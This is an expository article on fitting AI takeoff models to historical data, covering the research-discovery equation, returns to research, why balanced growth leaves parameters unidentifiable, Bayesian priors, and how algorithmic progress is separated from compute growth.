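# Calibrating AI takeoff models against historical progress data

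## What a takeoff model is and how it is fitted to the past

A takeoff model is a set of equations that simulates how fast artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so modellers use data from the field's recent history on how much computing power developers have used, how quickly their algorithms have improved, and how many people have worked on those algorithms. Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values so that its output matches this data.

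These models centre on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and the research makes better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds new systems which enlarge it again. Whether the loop leads to an "intelligence explosion" depends on how fast the workforce grows compared with the difficulty of finding improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo any person at intellectual work, since designing machines is itself work of that kind. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a growing workforce may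 only just keep pace with the difficulty, or may fall behind it. Modellers usually state the problem with an equation that an economist wrote for a different purpose.

### The discovery equation

The standard form is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

The left-hand side is the pace of algorithmic discovery, meaning how much A rises per unit of time.

- A is algorithmic efficiency: how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability, relative to a base year. Training compute, T, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, so A rose 700-fold.
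- R is research effort, the combined input from people, experiments and AI labour.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the pace of discovery to research effort. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If λ is 0.5, one per cent more effort brings half a per cent more discovery, and doubling the effort brings about 41 per cent more. Economists tend to expect a value below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. They call this the stepping-on-toes effect.
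- β (beta) measures how quickly further gains get harder as A rises, which economists call fishing out.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ A^(−β)

The left-hand side is now a percentage growth rate. With β at zero, a research team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year for ever. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve, so A climbs by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. Above 1, even those amounts shrink. (Many papers put a constant in front of the right-hand side for the productivity of a researcher. It only sets the units.)

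A takeoff model represents capability through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold. Multiplying the two assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, which is convenient but possibly wrong, since some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

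The equation comes from *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), which revised an earlier model by Paul Romer because that model's predicted link between the scale of research and the rate of growth did not fit the record of industrialised economies. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 applied this kind of equation to AI, with AI systems gradually taking over the tasks of hardware and software research. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, placed it in a simulated economy where investment and automation reinforce each other, though Epoch AI describes the model's numerical predictions as much less reliable than its qualitative ones. In the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated software progress alone, with the stock of compute fixed, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The AI Futures Model,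 described in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), added a separate variable for research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues recast the equation as a network of elasticities to study how strong the loop is before automation is complete.

### Balanced growth and the returns to research

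Most fitting starts from a special case called balanced growth, a state in which inputs and outputs each grow at a constant percentage rate. Suppose research effort grows at rate g_R and algorithmic efficiency at rate g_A. In the growth-rate form of the equation, rising effort pushes the growth rate of A up, in proportion to λ times g_R. Rising difficulty pulls it down, in proportion to β times g_A. The growth rate holds steady only if the two cancel:

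λ g_R = β g_A, and therefore g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

The ratio r is the returns to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that r is convenient because anyone who knows the two growth rates can calculate it by dividing one by the other, with no theory of how researchers find ideas beyond the equation itself.

The density of transistors on computer chips, for example, grew at about 35 per cent a year for decades, while research effort rose 18-fold. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses these figures to estimate a β of about 0.2, which gives an r of about 5 when λ is set to 1. The same exercise for the whole American economy gives a β of about 3, and so an r of about one third, because productivity growth stayed flat or fell while the number of researchers climbed. Extra research therefore produced much more progress in chips than in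 the economy at large. Jones chose the value of λ in both cases. A balanced history determines only the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values, which is a simple identifiability problem in statistics.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that research effort has roughly tripled too. That puts r at 1, the threshold at which the model's forecast changes.

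### When AI does the research

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips stays constant. If A measures how efficiently those chips run AI systems, doubling A lets a company run twice as many automated researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, or R = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of R gives

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and, after dividing by A again, the growth rate of A is c A^(λ−β).

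Everything depends on the sign of λ − β. When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. When they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and when λ is smaller the growth rate fades. Since r is λ/β, the condition for acceleration is r above 1. The substitution is older than its current users: according to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same move in 1985. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is the same, but the numbers are not comparable.)

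Chan and colleagues work through an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times faster than at the start, and a doubling takes roughly two weeks. If the values of λ and β were swapped and the starting doubling time stayed the same, the ninth doubling would take more than three years.

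That example deserves some suspicion because its λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research workforce more than doubles the pace of discovery, the reverse of stepping on toes. Setting λ to 1 while holding r fixed lengthens the year and a half to nearly two years. The change is modest, but it comes entirely from λ, which balanced growth does not determine.

The step from R to kA is also open to doubt. It is natural when A measures the cost of running AI systems, but the historical estimates of r use the cost of training them. Cheaper training gives a company a more capable system, but the historical data don't measure how many extra researchers that system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the relation is proportional, which they call "potentially questionable". They also leave out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, either of which could slow the loop even with r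 well above 1.

The shape of the equation is also a problem, because any power law with r above 1 sends A to infinity at a finite date, about 19 months out on the values above. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and treats the date as a sign that some unmodelled limit must take over before then. The more troubling point for forecasters, which Ord also shows, is that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt equals A log A, for instance, A outgrows every exponential but stays finite at all times. Choosing a power law excludes such paths before anyone has looked at data.

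Full automation is a limiting case. To model the stage before it, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two further elasticities, which measure how strongly research effort responds to AI capability and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. In the fully automated model above, the two extra factors multiply to exactly 1, so the product equals r.

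### Where the parameter values come from

Analysts can observe some values directly by counting chips, staff and, with more difficulty, the operations in a training run. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and staff at leading companies two- to threefold. Even these data have gaps. Evidence on the training compute of individual models has been scarce since 2024, staff totals include people who are not researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research budgets goes to running AI systems as researchers.

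Modellers infer other values, most notably β, by fitting. They cannot directly measure how fast ideas get harder to find, so they assume the discovery equation and look for the β that best fits the histories of A and R. But A is not directly observable either. Analysts usually compute it as a residual, the part of the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists compute productivity from the output that labour and capital do not explain. The fit for β therefore uses a series that itself comes from an earlier fit, and errors in the first carry into the second. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, to tenfold for the whole development process. Replacing threefold with tenfold in the calculation above, with research effort unchanged, raises r from 1 to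 about 2.1.

R is no easier to measure. Erdil and colleagues ask whether the input for a chess program should be the people working on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. When a field is young, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, so the choice affects the estimate of r. They would like to use the data to find which measure of effort best explains progress, but often none of the candidates significantly improves on a model with λ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect.

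Modelers set the remaining parameters by judgment. A takeoff model needs an estimate of how much faster research goes when the researcher is better at it than any human, and there is no history of such researchers to fit. The AI Futures Model depends heavily on one such parameter, the research taste of AI systems beyond the human range. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* states that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". A guess can be well informed, but a good match with the past is no evidence for a parameter that had no influence on the past. In a simulation with many parameters, it can be hard to tell which ones those are.

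### Calibration and validation

Validation, unlike calibration, compares a model's output with observations not used to choose its parameters. A flexible enough model will match almost any history after calibration, so that match alone is weak evidence that the model is right. A match in validation is stronger evidence because the model could have failed to fit the new observations.

Economists have tested growth models in this way. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) tested a prediction shared by many theories of the time, that a permanent change in certain policy variables should permanently change the rate of growth. American growth rates showed no large and lasting changes. The models could fit that record only if the variables had not changed permanently or if their changes had cancelled out. For many of the models neither was true, so Jones rejected them. The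 rejection did not depend on the choice of parameters, because the fault lay in the models' structure.

Takeoff models have been tested less against later data. Davidson's 2023 model, run with the parameter values Davidson chose, predicted AGI (AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional) in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than those values assumed, and updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original settings did badly in this comparison, mainly because they underestimated growth in the inputs. The comparison is a weak test of whether the model handles the feedback loop correctly, because AI was doing only a small part of AI research over most of those years.

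The broader evidence for the discovery equation has the same limitation. Chan and colleagues note that economists have validated such models against growth of a few per cent a year. Algorithmic efficiency in AI already grows far faster than that, and would grow faster still in a takeoff.

Modellers need an assumption that connects research done by people to research done by AI, and Cunningham and colleagues state theirs explicitly. They combine human researchers, automated researchers and experimental compute into the single quantity R, and assume that all of it acts on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Under this assumption, modellers can use data on human research to calibrate a forecast about AI research. The assumption may be reasonable, but data from the human period cannot test it. The published values of λ and β describe years in which people did most of the research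 and AI contributed little or nothing, so it is unclear how well a model that matches those years would describe a regime in which AI does the research.

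## Why one history fits many parameter values

The ratio λ/β determines whether the simplest fully automated loop accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β, which a balanced history does not determine.

Start with the discovery equation for the growth rate of A, with a constant θ for the productivity of research:

g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

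ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln A

Differentiating with respect to time removes the constant and turns the logarithms of R and A into their growth rates:

d ln g_A / dt = λ g_R − β g_A

The left-hand side is the rate at which progress speeds up or slows down. During steady growth it is zero, which gives the balanced-growth condition λ g_R = β g_A again. This is one equation with two unknowns, λ and β. If one pair of values fits, doubling or halving both gives another pair that fits equally well with a different θ. A longer or more accurate record of the same steady growth does not help choose between these pairs.

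Economists usually deal with this by assuming a value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two results from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for American productivity between 1930 and 2015. They estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is ¾. The ratio of λ to β is almost the same in both cases, 0.32 and 0.31, and both pairs fit the past about equally well. But if research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, discovery would speed up by a factor of 100 with the first pair and 32 with the second.

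### Three pairs with the same past

The gap can be much wider for AI. Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) has grown at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year and research effort (R) at 0.9. Then A multiplies by e^1.1, or about 3.0, each year, and R by about 2.5. Both rates are realistic. Ho and Whitfill used 1.1 for the growth of training efficiency in language models in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) put the growth of research labour at leading AI companies at 0.86.

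The ratio λ/β is then 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. Here are three of the infinitely many pairs with that ratio:

| λ | β | Past growth of A | Speed-up from 100 times the effort | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 1.1 a year | 4 times | about 4 years |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 1.1 a year | 16 times | about 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.1 a year | 250 times | about 6 days |

The speed-up is simply 100^λ, because the pace of discovery is proportional to R^λ. For the last column, suppose that automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight, and that from then on AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), as in the earlier model of full automation. Solving that equation gives a date at which A becomes infinite:

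t* = 1 / ((λ − β) g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump. For the first pair, λ − β is 0.055 and g₀ is 1.1 × 4, or 4.4, so t* is a little over four years.

Most of the spread comes from the initial jump in research effort. If AI took over research without that jump, g₀ would be 1.1 for all three pairs and the times would be 17, 8 and 4 years, a fourfold range compared with roughly 250-fold with the jump. The worked example from Chan and colleagues started from today's pace of progress, which is why the choice of λ made only a modest difference there. A forecast in which companies suddenly gain a huge automated workforce depends far more on λ.

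The figures in the last column come from applying the equation far outside the range of the data behind it, so they are not forecasts. The calculation increases research effort a hundredfold in an instant, which would take about five years at the past rate of growth. Six days is also much shorter than a single large training run, which can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. The equation contains no minimum time for any step of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity will not double within ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements.

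As long as research effort keeps growing at 0.9 a year, the three parameter pairs give the same forecast, so someone who only wants to extend the trend doesn't need to know λ. The forecasts differ only when effort grows at a different rate, which is the case takeoff models are meant to describe.

### What would separate the pairs

A change in the growth of research effort would separate them, because each pair implies a different delay before progress responds. The equation for the change in growth can also take this form:

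dg_A/dt = g_A (λ g_R − β g_A)

If the growth rate of effort changes and stays at its new value, the growth rate of A moves towards a new steady value, equal to λ/β times the new g_R. This steady value is the same for all three pairs, but they approach it at different speeds. After a small change, the gap closes at a rate of about β g_A, so it takes roughly 1/(β g_A) years to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size. This lag is 0.9 years for the pair with the largest β, 1.9 years for the middle pair and 3.7 years for the pair with the smallest. When both exponents are larger, progress responds more strongly to extra effort, and the difficulty of further gains catches up sooner.

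The difference is easy to see with a larger change. If the growth rate of effort doubled from 0.9 to 1.8, efficiency would eventually grow ninefold a year under any of the pairs. But one year after the change, it would be growing at a rate of about fourfold a year with λ at 0.3, fivefold with λ at 0.6 and sevenfold with λ at 1.2. An analyst with good annual data from before and after such a change could tell the pairs apart.

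A sudden jump in research effort would be better still. Doubling the effort overnight would multiply the growth rate of A by 2^λ, which is 1.2, 1.5 or 2.3 for the three pairs, and the extra growth would then fade. We could work out λ from the size of the initial rise in the growth rate and β from how quickly it faded.

Such data hardly exist for AI. Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate for software quality, which cannot show a lag, so they assumed that progress had been constant. They suspect this assumption may be wrong, because progress may have accelerated when reasoning models arrived. But an acceleration is hard to interpret without knowing its cause, which could be earlier hiring with a delayed effect or one lucky discovery. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions.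 Attributing the whole jump to a recent change in effort would give a badly wrong estimate of λ.

Trammell suggests creating the missing variation by experiment. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and compare their progress over a fixed period. If every group starts from the same algorithms and the period is short, differences in progress mainly reflect the returns to parallel effort, because the rising difficulty of later ideas has little time to affect the results.

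### Researchers and compute that grow together

Research effort combines researchers, human or automated (L), with the computing power for their experiments (K), and this creates a second ambiguity of the same kind. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas form that economists use for production:

R = K^ε L^(1−ε)

Here ε is the weight of compute, meaning the percentage increase in R from one per cent more compute. The growth rate of R is then a weighted sum, ε g_K + (1−ε) g_L, and steady growth requires

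g_A = (λ/β) (ε g_K + (1−ε) g_L)

If compute and researchers have both grown at constant rates, the history determines only the right-hand side of the equation as a whole, so different combinations of λ/β and the weights on compute and researchers can fit it. Ho and Whitfill use growth rates of 1.3 a year for OpenAI's spending on compute, 0.85 for its staff and 1.1 for efficiency. An analyst could match those numbers equally well by giving researchers all the weight and setting λ/β to 1.29, or by giving compute all the weight and setting λ/β to 0.85.

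The choice matters a great deal once compute stops growing. AI systems can then multiply L but not K, and the condition for acceleration becomes (1−ε) λ/β > 1. At these growth rates, that requires ε to be below about 0.16. Ho and Whitfill put ε at about two thirds, which reduces the effective returns to a third of λ/β, well below the threshold. They base this estimate on budgets, because an input's weight in a competitive market should equal its share of spending, and they guess that compute takes between 59 and 75 per cent of research spending. The method is reasonable, but it relies on that guess and on companies dividing their money efficiently. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on ε as well as λ/β, and the growth trend does not determine ε.

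The Cobb-Douglas form also fixes how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Cobb-Douglas has σ = 1, and at infinite σ either input can replace the other completely. If compute and researchers have always grown in step, σ can't be estimated from the data. Doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of σ, because neither input has to replace the other.

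If automation multiplies researchers by 100 while compute stays fixed, and the two inputs start with equal weight, research effort does not rise at all when σ is 0. It doubles when σ is 0.5, rises tenfold when σ is 1 and rises about fiftyfold when substitution is perfect. The two ambiguities compound. For the pair with λ at 1.2, a hundredfold increase in R speeds progress up 250-fold, but a hundredfold increase in researchers alone speeds it up only about 2.3 times if σ is 0.5.

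In practice compute has grown faster than staff, so the ratio has changed and the data contain some trace of σ. The trace is faint. At the growth rates above, and with equal starting weights, three years would multiply R by 25 if σ is 1 and by 20 if σ is 0.5. A small change in the assumed weights could hide that difference, and so could ordinary errors in measuring A. (A similar ambiguity affects A itself, because training compute grew while algorithms improved.)

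Modellers therefore tend to take σ from other sources. Tadepalli's model, in which σ measures substitution between research tasks, uses a baseline of 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE and a range from 0 to 0.83. Raising σ from 0 to 0.83 multiplies the model's return to automating more tasks by almost six, with no change in any growth rate.

### Structural and practical identifiability

Statisticians and biologists have studied this problem for decades, because models of living cells often have many unknown parameters and few measurable outputs. They distinguish two ways data can fail to determine a parameter.

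Structural identifiability is about whether perfect data could determine a parameter's value. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter structurally identifiable if all sets of parameter values that produce the same output give it the same value. Under steady growth, λ and β are not structurally identifiable, and neither are the separate weights of compute and researchers. The elasticity of substitution is not identifiable when the two inputs keep a constant ratio. In each case, even infinitely many noiseless observations of the same kind would leave the parameter as uncertain as before. The ratio λ/β is identifiable if R is a single measured quantity.

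Practical identifiability concerns the limited, noisy data an analyst actually has. Wieland and colleagues require the data to give every parameter a finite confidence interval, but a finite interval can still be too wide for a forecaster to use. Once the growth of research effort has changed, the lag separates λ from β and makes them structurally identifiable, but a few years of noisy data may still leave both poorly known.

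Erdil and colleagues, for example, examined annual data on American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. Neither series grew at a constant rate, so the two exponents can in principle be estimated separately. But the series have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for this purpose by 1 − ρ², which reduces the 67 observations to about three. The estimate of λ, the exponent on research effort, was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Changing λ by one standard error changes the effect of a hundredfold increase in research effort by a factor of 44.

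The Stockfish data gave a much more precise estimate, because research effort followed the engine's efficiency much less closely. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on a shared platform. They estimated λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, so a change of one standard error in λ changes the same hypothetical speed-up by a factor of only 1.4. The uneven history that made it possible to estimate the exponents separately also made it unreliable to use the usual shortcut of dividing one average growth rate by the other. The shortcut assumes balanced growth, and here it gave a value of λ/β almost three times as high as the full fit. The full fit has a weakness too, since contributors may have run more tests when improvements looked likely. In that case part of the correlation runs from progress to effort.

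An analyst can check for these problems with a profile likelihood, fixing one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and recording how well the model matches the data. If λ is structurally non-identifiable, the match is equally good at every value, so the resulting curve is flat. If the match worsens in one direction but levels off in the other, the data limit λ on one side only, which is a sign of practical non-identifiability. Wieland and colleagues warn that the more common method, calculating standard errors from the curvature at the best fit, can produce a finite interval for a parameter that the data do not limit.

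Without such a check, the problem is easy to miss because fitting software still reports a single best answer. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* lists it as a common mistake to assume that an optimisation algorithm's estimate of a non-identifiable parameter is unique. When the curve is flat, the reported value may depend almost entirely on where the search began.

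### Different equations with the same past

Modellers in several sciences call it equifinality when different parameter values, or different model structures, reproduce the same observations. The three pairs of λ and β are equifinal for a history of steady growth. Two models with different equations can also be equifinal, which is harder to detect because an analyst who only varies the parameters of one model will never find the other.

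Trammell proposes such a rival to the standard equation. In this model, research effort counts only if someone can divide the work into useful parts, coordinate the people or machines doing them, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology. An example is a system that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. Whichever is scarcer, raw research effort or parallelisation technology, determines the rate of progress. Trammell thinks raw effort was usually scarcer in the past. If so, the model describes the same history as the standard equation, because growth in parallelisation technology did not affect past progress.

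Automation could make researchers abundant. If parallelisation technology then improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion is still possible but happens later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and progress does not keep accelerating. The past growth of A and R fits all of these outcomes.

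That history is still useful in Trammell's model, but only for ruling out an explosion on fixed inputs. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, both the model and the standard equation would rule one out. When algorithms have improved faster, the standard equation predicts an explosion, but Trammell's model leaves the question open until someone measures how quickly parallelisation improves.

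Ord changes a different part of the standard equation, its assumption that improvement is continuous. A company has to finish a new system before that system can help build the next one, and Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some positive minimum, A cannot become infinite at any finite date, however large the gain from each trip, though growth can still be faster than exponential. A model with a fixed generation time and the continuous equation could both reproduce years of steady growth, but only the continuous equation gives dates on which A becomes infinite. The differences between those dates are therefore less informative about takeoff than the differences in the initial speed-up, and even the speed-up assumes that a hundred times the effort can be applied in parallel.

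### Priors fill in what the data leave open

Some modellers hope to avoid the problem with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values chosen before seeing the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well each set of values explains the data, to get the posterior distribution. This works even with fewer observations than parameters, and it produces a median and an interval for every parameter.

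Under steady growth, all pairs of λ and β with the same ratio λ/β have the same likelihood, so the data cannot distinguish between them. These pairs form a straight line on a graph of λ against β. Because the likelihood is constant along that line, the posterior has the same shape as the prior there. The data narrow the distribution only across different values of λ/β.

Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which used a single figure for progress between 2012 and 2022, shows the size of this effect. They gave λ and β the same broad prior, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. This implies an interval for λ/β from 0.03 to 37.5, which the fit narrowed to between 0.8 and 2.4. The posterior for λ alone had a median of 1.41 and an interval from 0.29 to 6.0. This is also narrower than the prior, so the data may seem informative about λ.

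Nearly all of this narrowing comes from fixing the ratio under the same priors. With the ratio set to 1.45 (the simple growth-rate estimate for computer vision) and no other information, the median for λ is 1.2 and the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.27 to 5.3, close to the published result. Once the ratio is fixed, a very large λ requires a very large β, and that combination is unlikely under the prior. The published interval for λ therefore mostly reflects the prior. It is also useless for forecasting the effect of a jump in effort, since its lower end implies that a hundredfold increase speeds up discovery about fourfold and its upper end implies about a trillionfold.

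Forecasts have used these numbers. In their example, Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, which is an average of central estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who used the same Bayesian method with similarly broad priors. Ho and Whitfill write that the individual exponents "cannot be estimated well", though they hope that the ratio can be. The 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for a tenfold acceleration therefore depend partly on a prior that Ho and Whitfill chose because it was uninformative.

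A vague prior can also mislead about which values are likely. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, fitted a model of how a hormone binds to cells. Their first data set left six of nine parameters non-identifiable, so they limited each parameter to values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ to make the Bayesian calculation possible. One parameter fitted best at about 0.016, but largely because of these artificial limits, most of its posterior lay above 1, on a wide plateau where the fit was slightly worse and there were far more values to sample. After they added data from a new kind of experiment, the posterior settled near the original best fit.

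Priors can still be legitimate. An economist may have good reason, such as the stepping-on-toes effect, to think that λ is below 1, and adding that belief to a model is better than pretending to have none. Wieland and colleagues accept informative priors that come from real knowledge of the system, but object to priors chosen to make a calculation work, because these hide the problem. A simple test is to repeat the fit with a different prior. If the estimate of λ changes but the match to the data does not, any part of the forecast that depends on λ depends on the modeller's judgment.

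### More parameters and worse extrapolation

When a simple model fits badly, it is natural to add to it. According to Wieland and colleagues, modellers in biology usually add complexity until the model matches the data, and end up with parameters and predictions that the data do not determine. An extra free parameter can never make the best fit to the existing data worse, because the fitting procedure could always set it to zero, but it can make the model's extrapolations worse.

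Suppose an analyst fits separate exponents for compute and researchers, without requiring them to be positive or to have a particular sum. At the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use, and with β at 0.5, exponents of 0.25 for compute and 0.26 for researchers match the trend, but so do exponents of 1.0 and −0.88. The choice between these, and among all the other combinations on the same line, will depend on which best matches the random fluctuations in the data. Yet having a hundred times as many researchers makes progress 3.4 times faster under the first combination and almost stops it under the second.

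Any modeller would immediately reject the second result. But the same fluctuations could equally have produced exponents of 0.1 and 0.49, which imply a nearly tenfold speed-up and look sensible, so nobody would have a reason to question them.

Validation on held-out data gives some protection. Erdil and colleagues fitted their Stockfish model to the first 80 per cent of the observations, then compared its predictions for the rest with those of a model in which effort had no effect. Including effort improved the predictions slightly, so the extra parameter was worth having in that case. They had to split the data after the 2020 jump, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mainly on which model allowed for sudden jumps. Even a clear improvement would have tested the model only at levels of effort similar to those in the data.

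Cutting a takeoff model back to a few well-determined parameters, the usual remedy in statistics, is riskier than it sounds. Removing a parameter from an equation fixes its value without anyone having to defend the choice. The standard discovery equation omits any limit on parallel research, which is the same as setting that limit to infinity, and a single measure of research effort assumes one way of combining people and compute. A small model can therefore give narrower forecasts than a large one while leaving out the uncertainty that matters most after automation.

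## Separating algorithmic progress from compute growth

The three pairs of λ and β were all based on a growth rate of 1.1 a year for algorithmic efficiency. That rate is a residual rather than a direct measurement. Analysts subtract the part of the capability gain that extra training compute explains and call the rest algorithmic progress.

Suppose that capability, C, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

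C = k (ln A + ln T)

Here k is the gain in capability from each unit of log compute. Differentiating with respect to time and rearranging gives the residual:

g_A = (dC/dt) / k − g_T

Growth in capability and in training compute can be measured with some difficulty, but k is harder to estimate. If an analyst sets k too low, they will attribute too little of the past gains to compute and most of them to algorithms. A history in which compute and algorithms both improved steadily can't determine k, because every value of k has a matching g_A that fits equally well. To estimate k, an analyst needs models that differ in compute but not in algorithms.

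### A regression on past language models

The threefold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues assumed comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard collections of text, and about 231 had enough information to use. The score was the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They started from a known scaling law:

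loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the publication date, even if the real model and dataset stay the same size. The fit gives separate growth rates for effective parameters and effective data, which add up to the growth rate of A.

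They compared around 90 versions of this model by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, usually rounded to three. Between 2014 and 2023, progress at about this pace compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, while training compute grew about a million-fold.

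The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation of the fitted trend. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving close to that. They also tried versions in which better algorithms change the exponents p and q over time, so that gains depend on the size of the model. These versions predicted the left-out observations nearly as well as the preferred one. This is another case of equifinality, and it is a problem because size-dependent and size-independent gains have different consequences once compute stops growing.

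The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which Parker Whitfill argued is false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute, and its estimate of g_A is too low. The estimate is too high if small developers make up for their lack of compute with better algorithms. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, conceded that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the published estimate.

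### Stitching benchmarks together

Loss on old text collections is a narrow measure of what current systems can do, and most benchmarks last only a year or two before models score close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one long scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and that

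score = σ( s (C − D) )

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. (The scale has no natural zero or unit, so one benchmark, WinoGrande, fixes both.) The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

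The estimate of k comes from comparing models within families, each trained by one developer with the same recipe at several sizes. This improves on the earlier regression because algorithms hardly vary within a family. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series and each with four models. The values of k were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168.

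The result of the residual formula depends heavily on these twelve models. If the growth rate is 0.55 for capability and 1.5 for training compute (about 4.5-fold a year), the average k gives a g_A of 0.55/0.168 − 1.5, or about 1.8. A then grows sixfold a year, which matches the published central estimate. With the k of LLaMA 2, it grows three- to fourfold a year, and with the k of LLaMA 3.1, more than twentyfold. The published range, including statistical error, runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of LLaMA 3.1 and don't know why it differs so much, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

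They also estimated k without the families, by fitting a single line through all the models with known compute. Its slope is 0.22, but this includes the effect of better algorithms, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Using this k lowers the estimated growth of A from 6-fold to 2.7-fold a year on the same dataset. Estimating k from the families is better justified but relies on far fewer observations.

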